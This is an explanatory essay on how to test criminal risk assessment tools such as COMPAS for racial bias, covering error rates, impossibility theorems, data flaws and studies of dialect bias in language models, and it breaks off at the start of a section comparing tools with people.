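# Racial bias in criminal risk assessment algorithms as a question of machine behaviour

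## The question and the tools it is asked of

Courts, probation services and parole boards use risk assessment tools, which are formulas or programs that turn facts about a person into a score for the chance that they will reoffend or miss a court date. A high score can count against release, so it matters whether the tools treat racial groups alike. *Machine behaviour*, a review article by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues published in Nature in April 2019, gives this question as one example of what a new science should study: "Does the algorithm discriminate against a racial group in granting parole?"

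The new science of machine behaviour, named after the article's title, is the empirical study of what algorithms do in their real surroundings, whatever their designers intended. Its model is ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues had two reasons for studying algorithms from the outside. Companies often keep their source code and training data secret, so outsiders can observe only the inputs and outputs. Code that is open can still be a poor guide to what a system does once it is given new data and people react to it. Even if a parole formula fit on one page, its effect on Black and white prisoners would depend on whose records went into it and what the board did with the result.

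Rahwan and colleagues point out that when a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible, but it is still useful to know how dogs behave. Likewise, an algorithm's behaviour is worth studying even though the algorithm is not to blame for it. "Discriminate" in their question therefore describes a pattern in results, which a tester can look for without looking for a motive.

Two of the scales of study in the review matter for parole. At the scale of the individual machine, a tester examines the tool alone: which cases get which scores. At the hybrid scale the object is the machine together with the humans who use it. A tool could score two groups evenly while judges act on high scores more often for one of them, and the reverse could happen too, so evidence from one scale does not settle the other. (The remaining scale, groups of machines acting on one another, has more to do with trading programs.)

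Rahwan and colleagues also borrow four kinds of question from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen. For a risk score, these would be roughly which answers push the score up (mechanism), which data determined its weights (development), what keeps agencies using the tool (function), and which earlier tools it descends from (evolution). Under the individual scale, they also ask whether an algorithm that scores recidivism (reoffending) for parole decisions would behave unexpectedly on data very different from its training data. This also matters for race because a formula fitted mostly to one population may rank people in another inaccurately.

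The text of the review doesn't name any particular tool, but the review cites two studies of one, COMPAS: *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, and *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid.

### What COMPAS is

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a US company that became part of equivant in 2017, developed it in 1998 and sells it as proprietary software. Agencies can use it at almost any stage of a case. The page that introduces equivant's *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) mentions modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison and parole work. Before trial, officials advising on release may use only the scale for failure to appear in court. Probation officers may use the violence and recidivism scales to sort their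 caseloads.

Michigan is one example of how the scores reach sentencing and parole decisions. Under the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), staff assess adult offenders during the interview for the presentence report, which a judge reads before sentencing. A different version, COMPAS Reentry, covers prisoners who may be released, and its results "assist in the parole decision-making process". The algorithm therefore does not grant parole, and the question in the review strictly belongs to the hybrid scale. In a Michigan pilot that put COMPAS information, chiefly on treatment needs, into almost 350 presentence reports, the two judges involved said that it had not altered their sentences but had changed the probation conditions they attached. The judges reported this themselves, and nobody could have learned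 or checked it from the software.

The input is a questionnaire. ProPublica counted 137 questions, none of them about race. Defendants answer them, or officials fill in the answers from criminal records. Some ask whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take drugs illegally, or how often the person got into fights at school. Others ask whether the person agrees with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal".

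Not every answer affects the risk score, because COMPAS also measures needs, such as housing or drug treatment. The Michigan Department of Corrections warns that many of the questions play no part in the risk calculation. Most of the indicators used in that calculation are things a person cannot change, such as age at first arrest, criminal history and past failures to comply with supervision. Substance abuse, education and employment also count. A question about a parent's imprisonment looks bad, but its inclusion is weak evidence that the answer raises anyone's risk score.

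Northpointe has published the general form of one scale, for violent recidivism. The score is a weighted sum of five quantities. It falls with current age and age at first arrest, and rises with history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with work and education. The company has said that each weight reflects how strongly the item correlated with later violent offences in its own study data. It has not published the weights, so nobody outside the company can recompute a score.

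COMPAS gives a person a score from 1 to 10 on each scale. A sample of Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment* has separate bars for violence, recidivism and failure to appear. Northpointe explains in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that the software ranks a person's raw score against those of a norm group of other offenders and reports which tenth of the group it falls into. Someone with a 4 scores higher than 30% of the norm group and lower than 60%. Scores of 1 to 4 typically count as low risk, 5 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as high.

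The scale by itself does not give a probability of reoffending, although people easily misread a 7 as a 70% chance. Each agency selects its own norm group, for instance prison inmates only or a mixture of people in prison, in jail and on probation, so identical answers can produce a 6 in one place and a 7 in another. The norms in the 2012 guide came from more than 30,000 assessments made across the United States between January 2004 and November 2005. Whether they suit a particular county's defendants years later is a practical example of the review's question about unfamiliar data.

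### Measuring the errors

To find out whether a tool errs more often against one group, a tester needs people's scores and a record of what they did afterwards. That record nearly always consists of arrests or convictions. Michigan's version of COMPAS, for example, defines risk as the likelihood of arrest for a felony within three years. The tester also has to choose a cutoff that divides the ten possible scores into two labels. Here are 100 invented defendants sorted this way.

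| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Labelled low risk | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group recorded as reoffending, here 40 of 100 people, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of those who did not reoffend that the tool had labelled high risk, here 20 of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of those who did reoffend that the tool had labelled low risk, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The positive predictive value is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffended, here 30 of 50, or 60%.

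The same 20 people make up a third of those who did not reoffend and two fifths of those with a high-risk label. The first figure matters to a defendant who knows he will not reoffend, while the second is more useful to a judge who sees a high-risk label and cannot know what the defendant will do. Error rates also depend on the cutoff score for the label. If a tester lowers it from 8 to 5, more people are labelled high-risk, so the false positive rate cannot fall and the false negative rate cannot rise.

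Calibration does not require a cutoff score. Here, a tool is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. For example, if half of the Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, half of the white defendants with a 7 should as well. The table cannot show whether a tool is calibrated, because it merges the scores and covers only one group.

### Changing the input or comparing groups

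These measures assume that the tester compares real groups of people. A tester must choose at the start between this approach and a changed-input test, in which the tester changes only the signal of race in a single case and sees whether the output changes. The advantage of a changed-input test is that everything else about the case stays fixed, so any systematic difference must come from the change.

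The test is nearly useless for COMPAS because race is not an input that can be switched. A Black and a white defendant with identical answers get identical scores, but this rules out only the direct use of race. Answers about arrests, schooling and work can differ between racial groups on average, and age at first arrest depends on where police make arrests as well as on what people do. A tester could change those answers instead, but they may really predict reoffending, so it would be unclear what the test measured.

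Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are better suited to this method. They take in free text, which can signal race through a first name or a dialect even when nobody has recorded it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied the method to criminal trials. They adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects without being told anything else about them. Their material included 2,019 tweets in African American English (also called African American Vernacular English), each with a translation into standard American English, and a set of unpaired tweets in both dialects.

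The researchers put each tweet into a prompt about an imaginary trial in which the tweet was the only evidence. They then computed *P*(*x* | *v*(*t*); *θ*), the probability that a model *θ* gives to a word *x*, such as "convicted" or "acquitted", after a prompt *v* containing the text *t*, and counted which outcome was more probable. For an unspecified crime, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured death over life in prison in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases respectively. These rates combine the translated pairs with the unpaired tweets, which can differ in topic as well as dialect, though Hofmann and colleagues found broadly consistent results for the two sets. They also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that a general penalty for non-standard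 writing could not explain the stereotypes behind the gap.

The models in the experiment, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are now old, but one of the findings has lasted better. Training on human feedback had made the models' statements about African Americans more favourable when a prompt mentioned them openly, but it had no clear effect on the associations triggered by dialect, which a tester who only named the race would have missed.

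Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found much the same split in 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated writers as less hireable when matching texts were in African American English rather than standard English, with "yes" answers falling by about 30 percentage points on average. When only a first name changed, all 19 slightly favoured Black names, by about 3 points, although the gap was not statistically significant for any single model. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. On an item about prison, which tested judgments of the writer rather than sentencing decisions, Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme of the models, linked 22% of the African American English texts with imprisonment and none of the standard English texts.

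Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, came closer to sentencing. They took 1,100 real Chinese judgments, altered one fact at a time, and asked models for a prison term. Their main equation was

ln(months + 1) = constant + *α* × (changed fact) + (effect of the case) + error.

The case effect absorbs everything that stays the same within a judgment, so *α* measures the effect of the changed fact alone on sentence length. Of 15 models set to give their least random answers, 14 showed more significant effects than chance would produce. But the changed facts covered 65 characteristics, from the defendant's sex to the level of the court, and ethnicity was only one of them, so this total doesn't establish racial bias. The predicted sentences also differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, which is reason enough not to use these models for sentencing, whether or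 not they are biased.

How a tester asks the question can change the answer. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and had three models rate them for traits such as intelligence and aggression. The gap between the dialects grew when a model was given both versions together. It grew again when the prompt named the dialect, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues' findings would suggest. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two further results that support this point. Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, found that different cues for the same group shift a model's responses in ways that overlap only partly, so even the direction of the bias can depend on the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in applications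 for jobs, loans and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In their study, whether the model rated or ranked the applicants had about as much effect as who the applicants were.

A changed-input test shows how one cue affects one output for one form of question. That is useful to know about a language model, but finding no bias when names are changed would be a poor reason to trust the model with defendants' own statements.

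Researchers who compare real groups do not have to choose a cue for race, because they take race from the records. The scores already reflect whatever the questionnaire picks up about race indirectly. But real groups differ in more than race. If their recorded base rates differ, a gap in error rates may come from the tool, from the police and court records behind it, or from the arithmetic that ties the error measures to the base rate.

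## Comparing the tool's errors between racial groups

The best-known comparison of COMPAS's errors uses scores that ProPublica obtained through a public records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. The scores covered all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica chose the county because it is large and uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release people before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the method and the counts, so anyone can check the calculations.

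ProPublica excluded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. It then matched them by name and date of birth with the county's online criminal records up to April 2016. A person counted as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years of the score, the period given in Northpointe's guide for the recidivism scale. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. For the comparison of errors, ProPublica kept the 7,214 people with a full two years of information, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

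It also set a cutoff, counting every score of 5 or more as high risk. It merged COMPAS's medium and high bands in this way because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black, scored 1–4 | Black, scored 5–10 | White, scored 1–4 | White, scored 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |

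Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a high-risk label, a false positive rate of 44.8%. The rate for white defendants was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS had labelled 461 of the 966 white reoffenders low risk (47.7%), compared with 532 of the 1,901 Black reoffenders (28.0%). Overall, the labels were wrong for a similar share of each group, 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants, but false positives made up most of the errors for Black defendants and less than half of those for white defendants.

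*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with one false positive and one false negative. An 18-year-old Black woman who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend scored 8, but had no new charges two years later. A 41-year-old white man arrested for shoplifting tools, who had prior convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse. Such errors occur in every group (349 white defendants were false positives), so the finding has to rest on a comparison of error rates between groups.

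The racial gap in false positive rates persists at a higher cutoff. When only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which narrowed the gap in percentage points but widened it in proportion. On the separate scale for violent crime, the false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

ProPublica also fitted a regression to compare defendants with the same age, sex, number of earlier offences, seriousness of charge and outcome after two years. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to score 5 or more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the regression left out the answers about work, education and drugs that COMPAS also uses. Defendants who match in the regression can therefore still differ in ways that affect their COMPAS scores. The regression also holds the outcome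 fixed, which makes it another form of the error-rate comparison, with the same problems.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe disputed the finding, and Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan published a reply for the company later in 2016. They found that people labelled high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. ProPublica's own table also shows this. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a high-risk label, 1,369 reoffended, a positive predictive value of 63.0%. For white defendants, it was 59.1% (505 of 854). If anything, the label slightly understated the risk of Black defendants compared with white ones. The low-risk label did too, as 35% of the Black defendants who had it reoffended, against 29% of the white defendants.

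Reoffending rates for Black and white defendants match more closely when compared by score than by risk label. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among Broward defendants with a score of 7, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended. The scores are therefore roughly calibrated. The rates differ more within a label because each label covers a range of scores, and Black defendants had more of the high scores in that range.

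These figures are consistent with ProPublica's. Both calculations start with the same 805 Black defendants, but ProPublica divided that number by all Black defendants who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's measure divides it by all Black defendants labelled high-risk.

### Why the measures pull apart

One could still hope for a better tool that equalised both fractions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no imperfect tool can equalise them along with the false negative rate when the groups' base rates differ. The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be a group's base rate and *N* its size. The group has *pN* reoffenders, and the tool labels a share (1 − FNR) of them high risk, which gives

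true positives = (1 − FNR) × *pN*.

The other (1 − *p*)*N* people do not reoffend, so

false positives = FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*.

Among people labelled high risk, a share PPV reoffend and a share (1 − PPV) do not. The number of false positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number of true positives. Putting the two expressions into that statement and dividing by (1 − *p*)*N* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

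In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a tool had a positive predictive value of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups. The product of the last two factors is then 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.433 for both. For Black defendants, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.51/0.49, or 1.04, which gives a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, it is 0.39/0.61, or 0.64, which gives a rate of 28%. This 17-point gap appears even though nothing about the imagined tool favours either group.

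A designer could remove that gap only by creating another. Lowering the Black false positive rate to 28% while keeping the positive predictive value at 0.60 would mean missing 60% of Black reoffenders, compared with 35% of white ones.

The same formula can be used to divide the actual gap into three factors. In ProPublica's table, the false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders high risk, which contributes a factor of 1.38. The positive predictive value is slightly higher for Black defendants, which reduces the gap by a factor of 0.85. The difference in base rates is therefore the largest factor, but it does not explain the whole gap.

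Chouldechova's result concerns labels, and it needs a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They treat a score as a probability and ask for three things:

- calibration: in each group, a share *v* of the people who get the score *v* reoffend;
- the same average score, *x*, for the non-reoffenders of both groups;
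- the same average score, *y*, for the reoffenders of both groups.

To apply these conditions to COMPAS, a tester can replace each score with the share of people at that score who reoffended.

The proof adds up a group's scores in two ways. If 100 people have a score of 0.3 and the tool is calibrated, 30 of them reoffend, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of reoffenders, *pN*. But the total is also the non-reoffenders' scores plus the reoffenders' scores:

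(1 − *p*)*N* × *x* + *pN* × *y* = *pN*.

Dividing by *N* and rearranging gives (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*), and hence, as long as *y* is below 1,

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the left-hand side must be too, which means the base rates are equal. The only exception is *y* = 1, in which case *x* must be 0 and the tool predicts perfectly. With base rates of 51% and 39% and an average score of 0.60 for reoffenders in both groups, a calibrated tool must give Black non-reoffenders an average score of 0.42 and white non-reoffenders 0.26.

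Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold even approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or the prediction is approximately perfect. These limits apply however the scores are produced, so replacing COMPAS with a judge who wrote down a probability for each defendant would not remove them.

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates depends on requiring full calibration. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) defines a weaker condition called Spanning. Every calibrated tool meets it, and a tool can meet it and have equal error rates even in non-trivial cases. A court that accepted Spanning instead of calibration would lose the assurance that a given score means the same risk in each group, which is the main attraction of calibration.

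### Which measure should count

The argument for equal error rates starts from what a wrong label costs. A person who would not have reoffended gains nothing from a night in jail, and as Kleinberg and colleagues note, the non-reoffenders of the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Chouldechova worked out the effect for a simple policy under which everyone labelled high risk gets the longest penalty allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average Black penalty then exceeds the average white penalty by

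(longest − shortest) × (Black FPR − white FPR).

If the two penalties differ by 12 months, ProPublica's rates give an extra 2.6 months on average. No court follows a score so mechanically, and some agencies use a high score to offer people more help, in which case a false positive does less harm or even some good. Where a high score does lead to detention, though, innocent Black defendants still bear more of the harm from a calibrated tool's mistakes. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) builds on this concern by treating fairness as a fair allocation of the risk of being wrongly classified. Because there are counterexamples to requiring equal error rates, it proposes a principle that considers why the rates differ.

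Error rates depend on who is in the group, so a county could improve its figures by making more needless arrests. Suppose Broward's police had arrested another 500 Black people, all of whom scored low and did not reoffend. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% to 35%, but the 805 people wrongly labelled high-risk would be no better off.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think a single threshold for everyone is a better standard. They count each violent crime prevented as a benefit of 1 and each detention as a fixed harm of *c*. Detaining someone whose chance of violent reoffending is *r* is then worth *r* − *c* on average, so the best rule is to detain only people whose risk is at least *c*, whatever their race. They also proved that the best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each race. If the thresholds were 20%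 for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, a court would release a Black defendant with a 15% risk and detain a white defendant with the same risk.

To estimate the downsides of this, they fitted their own model of violent reoffending to data on 3,377 Broward defendants, without race as an input. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants.

| Rule | Detainees who are low risk | Violent crime by people released |
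|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | up 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | up 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | up 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person, and the increases in crime are relative to that rule. A drawback of the rule is that it detained a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants (40% compared with 18%), including among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime (32% compared with 14%).

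These estimates show that the trade-off was real in Broward, but not which goal should take priority. The 7% comes from arrests for violent crime in one county, and it assumes that detention harms every person equally and has no later effects, such as on their job or family. It also holds the number of detainees fixed. A county that could detain fewer people, or support more of them after release, would face different choices, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge.

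They also show why calibration and a single threshold are not enough to prevent discrimination. Suppose 20% of people in both groups reoffend, and anyone with a score of 30% or more stays in jail. An official who wants to release every white defendant could use criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignore the records of white defendants and give them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are jailed. A tester who has only the scores and outcomes cannot rule out this kind of design, and should therefore examine the inputs even when the scores are well calibrated.

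Some philosophers directly oppose the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and objected that talk of a trade-off assumes both measures capture something important. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, used an example with coins to argue that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then enters one of two rooms at random. The predictor uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It is hard to see how anyone could make these predictions more fairly.

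In Hedden's example, room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The rates differ because the coins in room B are closer to even, which makes them harder to predict. Of the 11 statistical criteria Hedden tested, only calibration held. Equal positive predictive value also failed (75% against 60%), so the argument rules out Northpointe's chosen standard as well as ProPublica's.

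Hedden concludes only that unequal error rates don't by themselves prove a prediction unfair. He allows that they may be some evidence that a tool is unfair, and that a fair prediction can contribute to an unfair decision. The rooms in his example also differ from races, because they have no history of oppression and don't influence anyone's coin.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) replied in *People are not coins* that the example leaves out what makes COMPAS troubling. The number on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas COMPAS scores a defendant from what other, similar people did. On their view, people have a claim to be treated as individuals, which other moral reasons can override. Predicting from other people's records goes against that claim, so it needs a justification, such as preventing serious crime. That justification may work only if the harm of wrong labels falls proportionately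 on different groups, and equal error rates could achieve this.

This leaves open the possibility that equal error rates are required, which is all that Viganò and colleagues set out to do, but it doesn't establish that they are. Hedden had also described a variant that weakens the reply, in which people are randomly assigned to two rooms and a well-calibrated predictor of reoffending, whatever features it uses, scores them. The error rates can still differ between the rooms, but the predictor still hasn't wronged anyone for being in room B. Chouldechova has a better argument for equal error rates. It concerns penalties, so it depends on what courts do with a high score and doesn't need to claim that the prediction itself is unfair.

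People disagree about how to measure bias, so calling a tool "biased" means little unless the tester names the measure. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice and ran a series of fairness tests on each. All four had higher false positive rates for Black people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. But among people the models predicted would not reoffend, Black people reoffended more often than white people, by 1 to 5 points, which Joshi counts as bias against white people. The simplest model, a logistic regression, had the largest gap of this second kind, even though its false positives were biased against Black people.

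Joshi mainly tests whether such gaps could be due to chance, and nearly all of them were statistically significant. But the test treats 250 training runs as independent when they share almost all of their data, so it overstates how certain the results are. It also doesn't measure how large a gap is. For the logistic regression, a difference of 0.1 points in false negative rates counted as "reverse discrimination", though a gap that small would hardly matter to any court.

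## Checking the outcome data and what judges do with the score

All the error rates for Broward County depend on ProPublica's record of who reoffended. Faults in such a record can create a racial gap, hide one or change its size, so a tester has to check the record before deciding whether the tool is biased.

### A mistake in the two-year cutoff

ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016. Anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of records after their assessment, so ProPublica should have excluded them from its two-year data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica excluded only those who had not reoffended, which left 998 reoffenders assessed after the cutoff date in the data.

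Sorting the data by date makes the mistake easy to see. Between 35% and 38% of the people in the file reoffended in each quarter before the cutoff, compared with at least 99% in the quarters after it. Removing the 998 people leaves 6,216 and lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
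| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | about 27% | 48% | about 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

(The corrected false negative rates follow from Barenstein's other figures.)

The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, because it removes only people who reoffended and those rates are calculated from people who did not. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 people removed had much the same scores as other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction has more effect on Northpointe's preferred measure, positive predictive value, which is the share of defendants labelled high-risk who reoffended. In the corrected data, nearly half of the Black defendants with that label and just over half of the white ones did not reoffend, and the gap between the two groups'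 positive predictive values grows from 4 points to 6. Northpointe had used the uncorrected data in its reply without noticing the problem.

Smaller faults remain in the corrected data. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that it had matched 3.75% of them to the wrong criminal records. It also left out the last 756 people on its list, and Barenstein could not find out why.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

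Even a perfectly processed file records only arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that police arrest 50% of them in the first group and 70% in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are then 20% and 28%. A tool calibrated to these records would rate the second group as riskier, although both groups reoffend equally often. Checking the tool against the same records cannot reveal this error, because its predictions match them.

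Unequal policing also distorts measured error rates, and not always in the expected direction. Suppose a perfect tool labels exactly the 400 real offenders in each group high risk. In the first group, 200 of them escape arrest and count as false positives among the 800 people with no arrest, a rate of 25%. In the second group, which is more heavily policed, 120 escape arrest and count as false positives among 720, a rate of 17%. The tool would look biased against the group that police watch less closely. Unequal policing can therefore shrink a gap in false positive rates as well as widen it. It also adds to the past arrests of people in the heavily policed group, which raises their scores.

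A tester needs evidence from outside the arrest records to find out whether police arrest one group more readily. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite survey data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. They argue that COMPAS scores are biased, that such models make the bias worse, and that correcting it need not reduce accuracy.

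For its first claim, the article compares the scores of Black people with those of otherwise similar people, using three statistical methods that weight or match the two groups. It puts the bias at 12% to 19%. The scores are real COMPAS scores from ProPublica's files, but the article wrongly calls the file a "training dataset". Northpointe has never released the data it used to build the tool. The article also says that the comparison controls for criminal history, but its list of variables contains age, sex, marital status and custody status, and nothing about earlier offences. Criminal history is one of the main inputs to COMPAS, so the "similar" people may differ in what the tool measures. The article describes the 12% to 19% figure inconsistently, as a difference in risk scores in one passage and a difference in recidivism rates in another.

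Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are responding to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who attribute Black defendants' higher scores partly to their longer arrest records, which do predict reoffending. The scores are also roughly calibrated, as Chouldechova found too. Both points rest on recorded arrests, so they cannot show that arrests are a fair measure of crime. But they could explain the 12% to 19%, and the comparison does not rule that explanation out.

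The claim that models amplify bias rests on a model trained to predict COMPAS scores, not on COMPAS itself. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained it using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the real scores and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. Part of this increase may come from sorting people into two labels. If 60% of a certain type of defendant have high scores and the model gives each type its more likely label, it will label all of them high risk. Northpointe did not build COMPAS by imitating COMPAS scores, so the result is weak evidence about whether COMPAS amplifies bias.

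To test what is lost when a model is made fairer, they adjusted their own models in two ways and checked the predictions against two-year outcomes for 1,244 people, using data with the cutoff mistake corrected. The article mixes up the names of the two kinds of error, and the reading below is the only one that makes its totals match the known base rates.

| Adjustment | Labelled high risk, did not reoffend | Labelled low risk, reoffended |
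|---|---|---|
| Similar share of each group labelled low risk | from 90 to 3 | from 231 to 421 |
| More equal error rates | from 141 to 39 | from 151 to 261 |

The first adjustment achieved equality by labelling about 98% of people low risk, which would make the tool pointless. The second hardly changed the total number of errors (292 before, 300 after), but about 100 fewer people were wrongly labelled high risk and 110 more reoffended after being labelled low risk. Whether that is worse depends on how bad each kind of error is, which is the same disagreement as before.

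Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that these reoffenders are people the police arrested, often for minor crimes, and that a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting violence. The logic is sound, but their data contain no measure of crime apart from arrests, so they have shown only that making a model fairer might not make it worse at predicting violence.

One remedy is to test tools on an outcome that depends less on the police. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) recommend placing more confidence in studies that use missed court dates or breaches of parole conditions as the outcome. This helps only when the court wants to predict that outcome.

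Another approach is to look at when arrests happen. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, followed 8,690 Broward defendants from their release. They compared Black and white defendants within the same COMPAS risk group, and for each day calculated

expected arrests in a group = all arrests that day × the group's share of people still free and not rearrested.

They then added up the differences between actual and expected arrests over time. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times and repeated the calculation after each shuffle. This method uses each person's records for as long as they last, so it needs no two-year cutoff.

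Han and colleagues found no detectable racial difference in rearrest among medium-risk or high-risk defendants. Among low-risk defendants, the share rearrested was eventually up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants. This difference became statistically clear on day 270, about nine months after release, but may have begun earlier. It remained when the researchers compared only people with identical scores.

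If arrests reflect crime, the low-risk label slightly understates the risk of Black defendants, which would be a bias in their favour. But if police watch Black people more closely after release, the label may be right and the arrest data misleading. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, work and support as a likely cause, but they also mention policing. Arrest data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

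### People with no recorded outcome

A defendant who stays in jail has no chance to reoffend, so nobody can tell whether a high score was right. These missing outcomes would distort the recorded reoffending rate little if judges detained people at random, but judges have information that a tool doesn't use, such as the police report. Suppose 100 defendants have a score of 8 and judges detain the 40 who seem most dangerous. If 18 of the other 60 reoffend, the recorded rate is 30%. If the judges chose well, the rate would have been higher had all 100 been released.

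Testing a tool only on released defendants can distort a comparison between races. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe a study of bail by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, who compared defendants with similar chances of release. The Black defendants had lower rearrest rates than the white ones, which suggests that judges had held them to a stricter standard. When judges do this, the Black defendants they release are an unusually safe group. The tool will then seem to exaggerate the risk of Black defendants even if it treats both groups alike.

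Jon Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two co-authors avoided much of this problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. Courts there had assigned cases to judges at random, and the most lenient fifth of judges released nearly 25 percentage points more of their defendants than the strictest fifth.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 out of a similar 100. Researchers know what the lenient judge's 90 went on to do. They can have an algorithm pick the 20 riskiest of them to detain, count the failures among the remaining 70, and compare the result with the strict judge's 70. This comparison uses only known outcomes. It can't cover defendants whom even lenient judges detained, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what those defendants would have done.

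The law also limited these judges to considering risk. A sentencing judge may imprison someone as punishment, and counting that as a bad prediction would be unfair.

### Comparing the tool with people

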